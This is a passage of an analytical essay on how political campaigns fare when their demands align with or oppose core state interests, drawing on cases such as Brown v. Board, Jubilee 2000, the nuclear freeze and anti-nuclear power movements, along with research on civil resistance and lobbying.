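*Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (Dudziak, 1988) quotes a 1946 letter in which Dean Acheson, then acting secretary of state, warned that discrimination at home was damaging relations with other countries and that American officials often had no good answer to foreign critics. The Justice Department quoted the letter to the Supreme Court in *Shelley v. Kraemer*, a 1948 case about agreements that kept Black people from buying houses. The department's December 1952 brief in *Brown v. Board of Education* gave nearly two pages to a later, more worried letter from Acheson. When the Court ruled in *Brown*,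 the Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, sent the news to Eastern Europe within an hour.

This is good evidence of a state interest because much of it predates *Brown* by years and diplomats who reported foreign criticism to Washington were not writing for the Court. However, campaigners had helped to create that interest, since the State Department had more to gain from ending segregation when it looked worse abroad. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which brought the *Brown* litigation, had also petitioned the United Nations about racial discrimination.

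The US government's interest in improving the country's image abroad gave officials a reason to support desegregation, but also to control who described American race relations overseas. In 1951 William Patterson of the Civil Rights Congress, a left-wing group, took a petition to the United Nations in Paris that accused the United States of genocide against Black Americans. The State Department took away his passport. The following year it sponsored a trip to Africa by Max Yergan, a Black activist and opponent of communism, who told an audience in Lagos that American race relations were moving towards full civil rights.

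The Cold War gave officials a reason to support desegregation, but they had to decide how much weight to give it. Not everyone who feared communism reached the same conclusion. Herman Talmadge, the governor of Georgia, thought it shameful to make policy with the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in mind, and other segregationists called integration a communist plot.

Dudziak presents the Cold War as one important cause among several and doesn't claim that it determined the justices' votes. Her evidence does much more to explain why President Harry Truman's administration sided with the plaintiffs than why the Court did. The Court had also ruled for Black plaintiffs in important cases before the Cold War began. In *Smith v. Allwright* (1944), for example, it struck down the all-white primaries that denied Black voters in Texas any real say.

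After *Brown*, judges had another reason to support desegregation. Southern officials openly defied the ruling, and the Court treated their defiance in Little Rock, Arkansas, as a threat to its own authority. Bell, who had litigated such cases, recalled winning over judges who were hostile to his clients but angrier at school boards that ignored the court. He saw a serious weakness in these victories, because orders that balanced the races in each school defended the courts' authority but did not guarantee Black children a better education. Campaigners who rely on a state interest may get only the part of their demand that serves that interest.

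### Whether the thesis can be refuted

Justin Driver, another legal scholar, argued in *Rethinking the Interest-Convergence Thesis* (2011) that Bell's categories of "Black interests" and "white interests" are too broad, since people within each group disagree about what their interests are. Bell's own article contains examples. Civil rights lawyers wanted racially balanced schools, while some Black educators preferred to build up good all-Black ones. Poorer white people felt betrayed by the elites who accepted *Brown*.

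Driver also thought that Bell understated how much the position of Black Americans had changed over time, and that he gave too little weight to the choices of Black citizens and white judges. Driver's most damaging objection is that the thesis can't be refuted. A defender can always find some white interest behind a win for Black plaintiffs and attribute a loss to diverging interests, so the thesis is open to the same circularity as the theory of state imperatives.

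Bell words his interest-convergence thesis broadly enough to fit very different motives. He allows remedies that "secure, advance, or at least not harm" important white interests, which covers reforms that white people gain nothing from. He also says that policymakers may count racial justice, or the appearance of it, among their interests. A judge who acts purely from conscience would then fit the thesis as well as one who worries about Soviet propaganda. *Trying to Save the White Man's Soul*, a note in the *Yale Law Journal*, goes further and proposes spiritual and democratic interests that always converge. But if interests always converge, convergence can't explain why school segregation fell in 1954 and not in 1934.

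Researchers can test a narrower version of the thesis if they specify the state's interest beforehand and use it to predict both when reform will come and where it will stop. The Cold War explanation does fairly well on this test. If officials mainly wanted to answer foreign critics, they needed a clear ruling more urgently than integrated classrooms, and by the end of the 1950s the Deep South states had not begun even token desegregation. But simpler explanations, such as the strength of white resistance, also fit this outcome.

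The word "only" in Bell's thesis is much harder to defend. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld broad desegregation plans in Columbus and Dayton, Ohio, when busing was deeply unpopular with white parents. Bell attributed these rulings to unstable majorities on the Court. That may be right, but it means Black plaintiffs sometimes won when, by his own account, interests had diverged. It seems safer to say that a shared interest makes reform more likely and tends to limit how far it goes.

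### Jubilee 2000

The late-1990s campaign for debt relief is a less clear case of shared interest. Jubilee 2000, which churches and aid groups organised from Britain, asked rich countries to cancel the unpayable debts of the poorest countries by the end of 2000. Its name came from the Book of Leviticus, which describes a jubilee every 50 years when people regain their land and freedom.

Creditors already agreed with part of this demand. Many poor countries could not repay their loans and kept having to reschedule them, so in 1996 the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund started a scheme to reduce the debts of heavily indebted poor countries, though its terms were strict and relief came slowly. Finance ministries had an interest in making the remaining debts payable. But no core state interest required them to cancel loans, and some officials feared that cancellation would encourage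 other borrowers not to repay. The parts of the demand that went beyond creditors' aims were mostly an inconvenience to them.

In June 1999 the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in Cologne and agreed to deeper and faster debt relief. The political scientist Joshua Busby examines two G7 members, the United States and Japan, in *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry* (2007).

Cancellation was cheap for the United States because budget rules valued the loans at what the government expected to recover, a small fraction of what the debtors owed. But Congress had to approve the money, and a few senior Republicans who disliked foreign aid could have stopped it. Campaigners approached them through churches and the singer Bono, who made a biblical case to Jesse Helms, the conservative chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Helms changed his mind, and in late 2000 Congress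 approved $435 million for debt relief.

Japan had more to lose because it had lent these countries far more. Its finance officials believed on principle that borrowers should repay, and a campaign based on Leviticus had little appeal in a country where about 1% of people are Christian. Japan still agreed to debt relief, which Busby attributes largely to the government's concern for its standing among the other rich democracies. It was due to host their next summit, in Okinawa in July 2000. If he's right, Jubilee 2000 influenced Japan mostly by persuading other governments first.

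Because both countries agreed, comparing them reveals more about the different routes to agreement than about what makes a government refuse. Elections also make the campaign's effect harder to isolate. Labour took office in Britain in 1997, and its finance minister, Gordon Brown, already favoured debt relief. Some 70,000 people formed a human chain around the 1998 summit in Birmingham, which made it politically easier for him to act by showing that voters cared. In Germany, Helmut Kohl's government resisted generous terms until it lost the election in autumn 1998, and Gerhard Schröder's government then supported them. Some of the change between 1996 and 1999 would probably have come without any campaign.

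By the end of 2000, 22 countries had qualified for relief under the new terms, but only Uganda had completed the process. Jubilee 2000 won part of what it demanded, and its influence was at most the difference between the old terms and the new ones. The American money would most likely have been missing without the campaign, because few members of Congress had any other reason to vote for it.

### The price of access

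Some campaigners in debtor countries thought the northern groups had settled for too little. In 1999 they formed Jubilee South, which argued that many of the debts were illegitimate and that debt relief should come without economic conditions. Critics of aligned campaigns often make a similar complaint, that groups which work closely with officials end up co-opted and ask only for what the officials are prepared to give.

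The environmental groups that John Dryzek and his co-authors studied tended to moderate their positions once governments admitted them. *The Perils of Political Inclusion* describes how groups also become bureaucratic, with large paid staffs, internal hierarchies, and specialists in fundraising and management.

Viewing lobbying as a subsidy to officials helps explain why groups that work with government may lose their ability to mobilise people. To be useful to officials, a group needs staff who can read a budget, draft a clause and respond at short notice. Staff need salaries, and whoever raises the money has to consider what donors and officials will tolerate. The group may become much better at getting meetings while losing the volunteers who could turn out for a large protest, even if the officials aren't cunning and the campaigners aren't corrupt.

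Moderation doesn't prove co-optation, though. In 1993 several large American environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the National Wildlife Federation, endorsed the North American Free Trade Agreement after President Bill Clinton's administration negotiated an environmental side agreement. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth opposed the treaty. The endorsers may have got the best terms available, or they may have lent their good name to a treaty that did little for the environment. To judge, one would have to compare what each group demanded before it had access with what it gave up and what it got. A group that drops a hopeless demand and gets an enforceable law in return has made a good bargain. A group that drops the same demand for a seat on an advisory committee probably hasn't. (Stephen Noakes has a separate term, advocacy drift, for goals that change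 under the influence of the state a campaign targets.)

In *Political Inclusion and the Dynamics of Democratization* (1996), Dryzek argues that a group should enter the state only if its defining aim fits one of the state's imperatives and enough opposition will remain outside. In his view, much of the pressure for further democratic change comes from that opposition. The first condition is hard to apply in advance, since the American environmentalists who took posts under Clinton presumably thought they met it.

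One reply to the co-optation objection is that a movement can combine inclusion with opposition, as Schlosberg and Dryzek suggest. Some groups can sit on committees and draft laws while others protest, refuse compromise and criticise the insiders when they concede too much. Officials may be more willing to negotiate with moderates if the alternative is facing protesters, and moderates can turn the protesters' anger into a workable proposal.

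Governments can also exploit such a division. The State Department helped Yergan travel and stopped Patterson from doing so, though both men spoke about the treatment of Black Americans. If officials can reward the groups they like and punish the rest, moderates may lose the outside pressure that gave officials a reason to talk to them.

### Nineteen openings from within the state

In the study that covers the Mexican food councils and the Philippine textbook monitors, Fox and colleagues looked at what happens when officials invite pressure. They searched for cases in developing countries since the late twentieth century where officials had taken concrete steps to make it safer or easier for excluded groups to organise, such as sending field organisers, funding grassroots groups, or giving citizens the right to inspect a programme. They considered about 75 cases and kept 19, with no more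 than two from any country. Most of the cases they rejected had involved no substantial action of this kind, so groups invited by a ministry have reason to worry that concrete support won't follow.

Fox and colleagues studied "power shifts", in which the excluded group gained leverage and kept it for at least several years, even if it lost it later. A power shift differs from a policy win because a group can gain leverage without getting the policy it asked for. They found power shifts in 12 of the 19 cases. They then traced each case step by step and used qualitative comparative analysis, which involves coding each condition as present or absent and looking for combinations that occur with power shifts. The table shows how often each condition appeared.

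| Condition | In the 12 cases with a power shift | In the 7 cases without |
|---|---|---|
| Reform-minded officials | 12 | 4 |
| Political transition, such as a new government | 9 | 4 |
| Intensive opening by officials | 12 | 0 |
| Intensive collective action | 10 | 0 |
| Intensive roadblocks | 5 | 7 |

Every case with a power shift had both reform-minded officials and an intensive opening, so the researchers call both necessary. Protest directly caused the opening in only three of the 19 cases. More often, the opening came about because officials who were weak within their own government wanted allies outside it, much as the Mexican food officials had.

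The groups involved worked with the state but also confronted it. Brazil's landless movement helped design a national policy for rural schools, but had to march to get the new government, led by a party it was allied with, to start carrying the policy out. When Mexican officials ignored complaints about poor deliveries, members of the food councils occupied the warehouses. Both cases suggest that a movement doesn't always need separate groups for cooperation and confrontation.

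The perfect match between intensive openings and power shifts may partly reflect hindsight, because the researchers generally knew how each case ended when they judged how intensive the opening was. An opening that lasted and produced results is likely to look more serious in retrospect than one that a new government shut down after a year. The researchers coded the cases independently and consulted the case authors about disagreements, which helps consistency but doesn't remove hindsight. Nineteen unusual cases also can't show how often openings occur, or whether groups without allies in government would have done better by protesting.

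Reformers lost power in 12 of the 19 cases, often after an election, so a group that relies on allies in office can expect to lose them. In the Philippines, a corruption scandal led the textbook monitors' senior allies to leave the education ministry, and the campaign stalled. The Mexican food councils' original allies were also long gone three decades after the programme began, but the stores were still supplying villages and a third of the councils remained independent.

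## Campaigns that confront core state interests

Officials refuse many demands because they think granting them would damage something the state needs. The more damage they expect, the more a campaign conflicts with state interests. The protesters' anger is a poor guide to the extent of this conflict. A government can end a riot over bus fares by giving up a little revenue, but granting a polite petition to scrap its nuclear weapons would be a much larger concession.

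### Four routes to a win

Officials facing an opposed campaign weigh what they would lose by granting the demand against what they would lose by refusing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government puts the cost of closing a naval base at 100 and the cost of ignoring the people who want it closed at 30. It will keep the base. Campaigners can change the result in four ways:

- They can raise the cost of refusal. Strikes, blockades or lost votes might push it from 30 to above 100.
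- They can split the governing elite, so that the decision passes from the navy to, say, a parliamentary majority that puts the cost of closure at only 20.
- They can persuade officials that the state's interest lies elsewhere. If admirals come to believe that missiles have made the base obsolete, their own estimate may fall to 25.
- They can obtain a smaller demand that leaves the core interest intact, such as moving the base's fuel depot away from a town, at a cost of 10.

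Nobody in government has figures for how much conceding or refusing would hurt it, and the two affect each other. If a campaign settles for moving the depot, half its supporters may be satisfied and leave, which makes its other demands easier to refuse. Officials can also make refusal easier by discrediting the campaigners, offering them a symbolic gesture or arresting them.

The political scientist Felix Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, lists five mechanisms through which movements change policy in Western democracies: disruption, public opinion, access to political office, the courts and international politics. Disruption and public opinion mostly make it more damaging for the state to refuse a movement's demands. Court action is harder to classify, because a judge can stop a project without considering how much the state needs it. It most resembles a split in the elite, since one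 part of the state overrules another that has different priorities.

Some older evidence suggests that campaigns do worse when they demand more of their opponents. According to Giugni, one of several reanalyses of William Gamson's data on 53 American protest groups found that the best predictor of success was a goal that did not involve displacing the group's opponents. This mattered more than allies, unity or a willingness to use sanctions. The finding supports the argument only indirectly, because displacing an opponent is different from damaging a core interest of the state.

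### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is a good test because it was enormous and had one clear demand, which it didn't get. In December 1979, Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed to peace groups that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* records that her Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race specified an immediate, mutual freeze that also covered missiles and new aircraft for carrying the weapons.

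The nuclear freeze campaign grew quickly, according to historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. In June, nearly a million people rallied in New York. That autumn, about a third of the American electorate had the chance to vote on a freeze, and voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held referendums. Support averaged around 72% in polls from 1982 and 1983.

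President Ronald Reagan's administration regarded the freeze as a threat to national security. In a May 1983 statement, now in the Reagan Library, Reagan argued that an immediate freeze would lock the United States into inferiority and put deterrence at risk. Forsberg's supporters replied that the two arsenals were already roughly equal. The campaign counts as opposed because officials believed the freeze would harm a core state interest, whether or not they were right. That interest had also outlasted a change of governing party, since Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, points out that the defence build-up began under Reagan's Democratic predecessor, Jimmy Carter.

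Congress voted on the freeze several times. The three most important votes were these:

| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | The House replaces the freeze text with a substitute | 204–202 |
| 4 May 1983 | The House passes an amended freeze resolution | 278–149 |
| 31 October 1983 | The Senate sets aside a freeze amendment | 58–40 |

The August 1982 substitute called for deep and equal reductions in nuclear weapons (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*). The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that the substitute differed in allowing a freeze only after both countries had made those reductions. Reagan telephoned members of Congress before the vote and wrote in his diary that the calls had paid off.

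The freeze resolution that the House passed in May 1983 gave supporters a smaller demand with very little content, and it left the core state interest intact. According to Voteview's summary, it let the United States go on modernising and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement, and replace old weapons one for one even after that. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that the resolution was also non-binding. In the Senate, where Republicans had a majority, even an amendment in favour of the freeze failed, according to Voteview.

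The campaign made it politically riskier for the Reagan administration to refuse a freeze. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that officials feared losing congressional funding for new weapons and losing the 1984 election. The White House responded with a group, chaired by McFarlane, that included the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department and sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze. According to Peterson, advisers also stressed abortion and school prayer to try to separate religious conservatives from the secular activists who ran the freeze campaign.

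American unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982, while Reagan was cutting social programmes and proposing to double the defence budget within five years. Peterson thinks the combination helped turn people towards the nuclear freeze. If so, the campaign was bound to lose some support in a recovery. The economy was growing fast by 1984, when the Democrats put the freeze in their platform and Reagan won 49 states.

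### Whether the campaign moved Reagan

No American government adopted the nuclear freeze, but several historians credit the campaign with the arms control agreements of Reagan's second term. Wittner argues that the campaign secured its objectives, because the superpowers had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s. That would be a large influence for a campaign that lost its main vote, and the evidence supports some parts of the claim much better than others.

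The evidence that the nuclear freeze campaign influenced the Reagan administration is strongest on the timing of talks. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018) says that the administration had wanted to modernise its arsenal before negotiating, and that the campaign made it start talks with the Soviets earlier. Reagan announced his proposal for strategic arms reductions in May 1982, two months after senators said they would introduce a freeze resolution, and talks opened in June. *Nuclear Arms Control*, an article published in The New Leader during the period, predicted that public pressure could push the White House into strategic talks sooner than it wanted. The prediction is useful because it was made before the outcome was known. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) also found, through a statistical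 analysis of the Cold War, that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks.

Knopf found that protesters had little influence over the details of a treaty once serious negotiations began. They had somewhat more influence over the agenda when they had a specific proposal that officials could accept. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower was open to arms control but had no particular wish to stop nuclear tests. American and foreign protests against radioactive fallout made a test ban the priority. The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. It dealt with most of the fallout but did little to limit weapons development.

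Reagan's change of tone is harder to attribute. From April 1982 he repeatedly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, the conservative organiser Terry Dolan complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration. But Reagan may have needed little persuading. He had supported abolishing atomic weapons as an actor in 1945, and Leffler (2018) argues that his wish to abolish nuclear weapons was sincere and mattered more than his arms build-up. Wittner's best evidence on Reagan's motives is a single remark from the autumn of 1983, when Reagan told Secretary of State George Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. The remark suggests that he had politics in mind as well as principle.

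The timing is evidence against giving the freeze campaign much credit for the treaties. The campaign peaked in 1982 and 1983. The Soviets walked out of the Geneva talks in late 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and the two countries agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles in December 1987. By then the campaign had dwindled and merged with another group. Leffler describes Reagan as Gorbachev's "minor, yet indispensable partner". A column in Slate adds that the timing of Gorbachev's rise owed much to his predecessors' failing health, which American campaigners could not have influenced.

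Wittner replies that Gorbachev met leaders of the Western disarmament movement, including freeze campaigners, and told an American newspaper in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed their demands. On this account, the campaign helped to persuade the Soviet government even though it failed to persuade its own. That is possible, but Gorbachev had good reason to flatter Western opinion, and a stagnant economy and an expensive army gave him other reasons to reduce arms. Private Soviet records showing that he changed his mind after such meetings would be much better evidence.

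Peterson thinks that Wittner gives the movement too much credit and that it had lost its force before the 1984 election. He also observes that former members have written much of its history. Cortright (2022), who led the disarmament group SANE in those years, takes the opposite view in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* but concedes that the House resolution did nothing to restrain the build-up. He points instead to narrower efforts, such as a parallel campaign against the MX missile that helped to cut the planned number from 200 to 50. Congress also later stopped paying for nuclear tests. In both cases campaigners asked Congress to withhold money, which it could do without Soviet agreement, and neither decision ended nuclear deterrence.

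### The same demand in France and Germany

Movements against nuclear power allow a better comparison, because campaigners made nearly the same demand of many governments at about the same time. Earlier studies had mostly compared the same few countries with strong movements, such as France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States. Kolb compared 18 countries, including Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, which never built a commercial nuclear power station.

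Kolb measured the percentage of its planned nuclear capacity that each country left unbuilt in the period before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In 1974, for example, West Germany's government aimed for at least 45 gigawatts by 1985, but it had about 16 by then, nearly two-thirds less than planned. The measure is simple and covers every country, but factors other than protest can also stop power stations from being built. After the oil crisis of 1973, electricity use grew more slowly than planners had expected, and construction costs rose. Kolb acknowledges that some scholars doubt whether protest caused the cuts, and he supplements the comparison with case studies of courts, disruption and public opinion.

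France had little oil or gas and a shrinking coal industry. After the oil crisis, its government decided to build reactors as fast as it could, and by 1990 they produced about three-quarters of the country's electricity. Giving them up would have meant importing much more fuel. West Germany was also eager to build reactors in 1974, but it had large coal reserves and got more than half its electricity from coal. It could abandon a nuclear plant more easily, and coal miners and their unions would not have objected.

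Germany and France also had different institutions. In February 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany, and a court halted construction the following month. An appeal court eventually allowed the plant, but by then the state government had lost its enthusiasm, and the plant was never built. French protesters had fewer institutions to appeal to, since a centralised government and a state-owned electricity company made the main decisions. In 1977 tens of thousands marched on the site of the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville, where a police grenade killed a demonstrator. Construction continued.

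The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt put most weight on such institutions when he compared France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States in 1986. Comparing France with West Germany can't test his view, because France had both the greater need for nuclear power and the fewer openings for its opponents. Sweden is a better test because, like France, it lacked fossil fuels, but it was much more open to campaigners. After a referendum in 1980, its parliament resolved to close all reactors by 2010, but successive governments put off most of the closures and eventually abandoned the deadline. Openness seems to have won campaigners a commitment to close the reactors, but the need for electricity then limited how far governments carried it out.

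Even France made concessions on single sites. François Mitterrand cancelled a nuclear plant at Plogoff in Brittany after he became president in 1981, and a left-wing coalition that included the Greens decided in 1997 to close the Superphénix reactor. Neither decision threatened the rest of the nuclear programme. Stopping an unbuilt plant is generally easier than closing a working one. Giugni cites the political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi's distinction between preventing a new disadvantage and winning a new advantage, and many of the movement's successes were preventive.

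Every government received the same alarming news about Chernobyl within a few days, so the disaster comes fairly close to a test of how a change in beliefs can affect policy. For this part of his study, Kolb compared the nuclear policy changes that followed in 14 countries, leaving out the four that had already given up nuclear power.

Responses to the Chernobyl accident varied widely. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and the country had shut its last reactors by 1990. Closure was comparatively cheap because the reactors had supplied less than 5% of Italy's electricity. In West Germany, the opposition Social Democrats resolved within months to phase out nuclear power, while Helmut Kohl's government created an environment ministry and kept the reactors running. France kept building reactors. The shock of the accident also differed somewhat between countries, because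 some received more fallout than others and French officials played down the danger.

In Germany, the Chernobyl accident divided the political elite over nuclear power long before it led to a change in the law. The Social Democrats took another 12 years to win a federal election and form a coalition with the Greens. Their government agreed a phase-out with the power companies in 2000. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl.

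### Campaigns to remove a regime

A demand that rulers give up power seems about as opposed to state interests as a demand can be. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or secede, each with at least 1,000 participants. They classified each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. To count as a success, a campaign had to achieve its whole aim within a year of its peak and have a discernible effect on the result.

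| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 53% | 26% |
| Partial success | 25% | 13% |
| Failure | 22% | 61% |

Chenoweth and Stephan explain the gap mainly by participation. Far more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army, and they come from more parts of society. Soldiers and officials are then more likely to have relatives in the crowd and less likely to obey orders to attack it. Large numbers therefore work through two of the four routes, by making it more damaging for the state to refuse the campaign's demands and by splitting the elite.

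These success rates can be reconciled with the idea that demands that threaten core state interests usually fail, because a state can survive the fall of its regime. In February 2011 Egypt's generals pushed out President Hosni Mubarak after 18 days of protest and kept their own power. The army had less to lose by abandoning him than by shooting thousands of people to save him. Secession, however, takes territory and revenue from the state no matter who governs it. None of the nonviolent secession campaigns in the dataset succeeded, and only 4 of the 41 violent ones did.

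Success rates have since fallen. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% did after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8%. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Chenoweth also thinks that movements relied too heavily on street demonstrations, which are easier to organise online than strikes but put less pressure on a government, and that rulers got better at dividing and outlasting them.

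Activists often quote a related finding, the "3.5% rule", according to which no government had survived a campaign in which 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and describes the figure as a historical tendency. The rule is also a poor fit for policy campaigns, because it concerns whether governments survive. In the United States in 1982, 3.5% of the population was about 8 million people, roughly eight times the size of the New York rally. Even if that many people had marched for the freeze, they would have been asking Reagan to change a policy, and he would have remained in office to carry it out.

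There are other reasons for caution. Most of these campaigns took place under authoritarian governments or foreign rule, where millions of people may share a grievance and have no chance to vote on it. Someone who wants a treaty or a ban on a technology usually faces an elected government that most citizens accept, and no soldier has to choose sides. The dataset compares nonviolent campaigns with violent ones, not with what would have happened if nobody had campaigned, so the 53% win rate is weak evidence of how much the campaigns influenced the outcome. The dataset also includes only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, so its failures leave out the many campaigns that never grew that large.

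### Repression

Some of the missing campaigns were small because people were afraid to join. Repression is one of the main risks of opposing a core state interest, and campaigners who help officials pursue their own aims seldom face it. In Gamson's sample, groups that suffered violence were less likely to succeed. Giugni describes a study of 60 protests in the Philippines, Malaysia and Thailand between 1960 and 1977, in which violent tactics mostly hurt the protesters' chances because they made repression more likely. Governments may prefer to attack groups that are already weak, so neither result proves that repression works.

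Democracies usually rely on milder methods. In November 1982 Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate the nuclear freeze campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, citing FBI and CIA officials, replied that there was no evidence the Soviets directed it. Such an accusation carries little political risk for a president and may frighten off the campaign's moderate supporters.

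A democracy that thinks its security is at stake can resort to violence against campaigners. In July 1985 French intelligence agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour to stop it from leading a protest against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The attack killed a photographer. The scandal forced the defence minister to resign and brought Greenpeace worldwide sympathy, but France continued testing until 1992 and resumed in 1995. It stopped for good in early 1996, only when officials judged that they could maintain their weapons without testing.

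Authoritarian governments can punish campaigners much more harshly, as China has done to Falun Gong practitioners and Tibetan activists. Organisers may go to prison, and their relatives may lose jobs or passports even if they never joined a protest. Win rates do not measure these harms. A campaign that risks its members' lives may have the same one-in-ten chance of winning as one that risks only their time. The people who start a campaign are often not the ones who suffer most when it fails, particularly when the organisers live abroad.

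## Allies, public opinion, cost and tactics

A demand's fit with state interests can't fully explain whether a campaign succeeds, since some aligned campaigns fail and some opposed ones get at least part of what they want. Mexico's village food councils and the Philippine textbook monitors both served their governments' aims, for example, but only the councils lasted. Four other conditions may explain some of the difference: whether senior officials take up the demand, whether the public supports it, what it would cost and who could veto it, and whether the campaign's tactics suit the political setting.

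### Official allies

Most lobbies have allies in government. *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner, 2014) cites a late-1990s survey in which 83% of Washington lobbyists could name a congressional committee that supported them, and 64% could name a hostile one. Officials who agree with a campaign are therefore common, but campaigns need officials who will also use their own time and reputation to advance the demand.

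The best evidence on how much such allies matter comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), a study of 98 issues before the US federal government between 1999 and 2002. The researchers found the issues by asking lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, which avoids the usual bias towards famous causes. The issues ranged from trade with China to the details of Medicare payments. For each issue, the researchers identified the important participants and counted those who wanted the same outcome as one side, even if they had never met. There were 214 sides and 2,221 participants, about 40% of them government officials.

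Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, reported that policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 lobbying issues after two years and on 58, or roughly 60%, after four. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot. He also compared how often a side won when it had more of a particular resource than its opponents.

| What the side had more of | Issues compared | Share of issues it won |
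|---|---|---|
| Senior officials as allies | 23 | 78% |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 35 | 63% |
| Mid-level officials as allies | 48 | 60% |
| Lobbying expenditure | 58 | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 58 | 50% |
| Members | 58 | 50% |

The side with more money or more members won about half the time. Overall, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

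Money may still matter. Baumgartner argues that existing policy already reflects who had power in the past. A rich industry that wanted a tax break probably got it years ago and now lobbies to keep it. Rich and poor groups are also often on the same side. Opponents of a patients' bill of rights reported spending $41 million on lobbying and supporters reported $20 million, but the biggest single spender, the American Medical Association, was a supporter.

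The 78% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 23 issues, with 18 wins, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 90%. It also includes sides that only wanted to keep a policy as it was, which is much easier than changing one. For sides that wanted change, Baumgartner estimated a 24% chance of success if the administration did not actively oppose them and 6% if it did. This is the study's closest comparison of aligned and opposed campaigns, but presidents also oppose things for party reasons, and the statistical model explains little of the variation. Many of the participants were companies and trade associations, so the results may not apply to civil society campaigns.

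Officials may also join campaigns that were going to win anyway, which makes it hard to tell whether their support causes success. Mahoney and Baumgartner think this happens to some extent, because officials have little time, want successes to show for it, and so take the lead where a strong side has already formed. Sides with White House support attracted 77% more officials than sides without it, other things being equal. If officials put their names to ten bills, eight of which already had the votes, the bills with official allies would have an 80% success rate even if the officials contributed nothing.

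The researchers did not record when each participant became involved, so their data can't settle this. Mahoney and Baumgartner believe, based on their interviews, that groups usually recruit officials rather than the other way round. But an official whom lobbyists recruited may still have chosen a side that was likely to win.

Senior officials can do some things that lobbyists can't. A congressional opponent of the China trade deal complained that the White House could win over members by helping them with a road project or another bill. The Philippine textbook campaign stalled after it lost its senior allies because of a scandal, not because it already looked likely to fail. Senior allies probably cause some wins, though fewer than the gap between 78% and 50% suggests.

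### Public opinion

A campaign's popularity may win it both allies and votes, in which case neither the allies nor the campaigners deserve much credit. In 2002 the sociologists Paul Burstein and April Linton used this possibility to challenge the whole field. Politicians want to be re-elected, so they have good reason to follow the majority on issues that voters care about. Helping a group that opposes the majority would lose them votes, and they would probably do what the majority wants even if no group pushed for it.

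Burstein and Linton reviewed research in leading journals and found that parties, interest groups and movement organisations affected policy no more than about half the time. They suspected that some of these effects would shrink if researchers took public opinion into account, which most had not done. They accepted that a group can make a difference when it gives politicians information or resources relevant to their re-election.

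Amenta, Caren and Olasky (2005), in *Age for Leisure?*, replied with a study of the American pension movement that did control for public opinion. They looked at state spending on old-age assistance in the 1930s and 1940s and at a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions. They report that states spent more when more legislators endorsed by the movement were in office, and that senators' votes depended partly on the movement's electoral work. The movement therefore had an effect beyond public opinion, but it did so by helping and threatening politicians at elections, which is the exception that Burstein and Linton allowed.

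Controlling for public opinion can also hide a campaign's influence. Suppose campaigners raise support for a ban from 40% to 60%, and legislators who follow the polls then pass it. A study that holds opinion constant would miss the campaigners' influence because it worked through opinion. If a disaster had raised support instead, a study that ignored opinion would wrongly credit the campaigners with the ban. Researchers need to know why opinion changed to tell these cases apart, but they seldom have that information.

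Others doubt that politicians follow the majority. US federal policy agrees with majority opinion about two-thirds of the time, but that may be because the majority often agrees with more influential people. Hertel Fernandez (2022) summarises a well-known study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared policy with the views of Americans at different income levels. They found that middle-class opinion had no effect on policy once they accounted for the views of the affluent, and that business groups had more influence than groups representing the general public. However, affluent and middle-class Americans want the same thing on most issues, which makes their effects hard to separate. Newspapers went too far when they declared the country an oligarchy.

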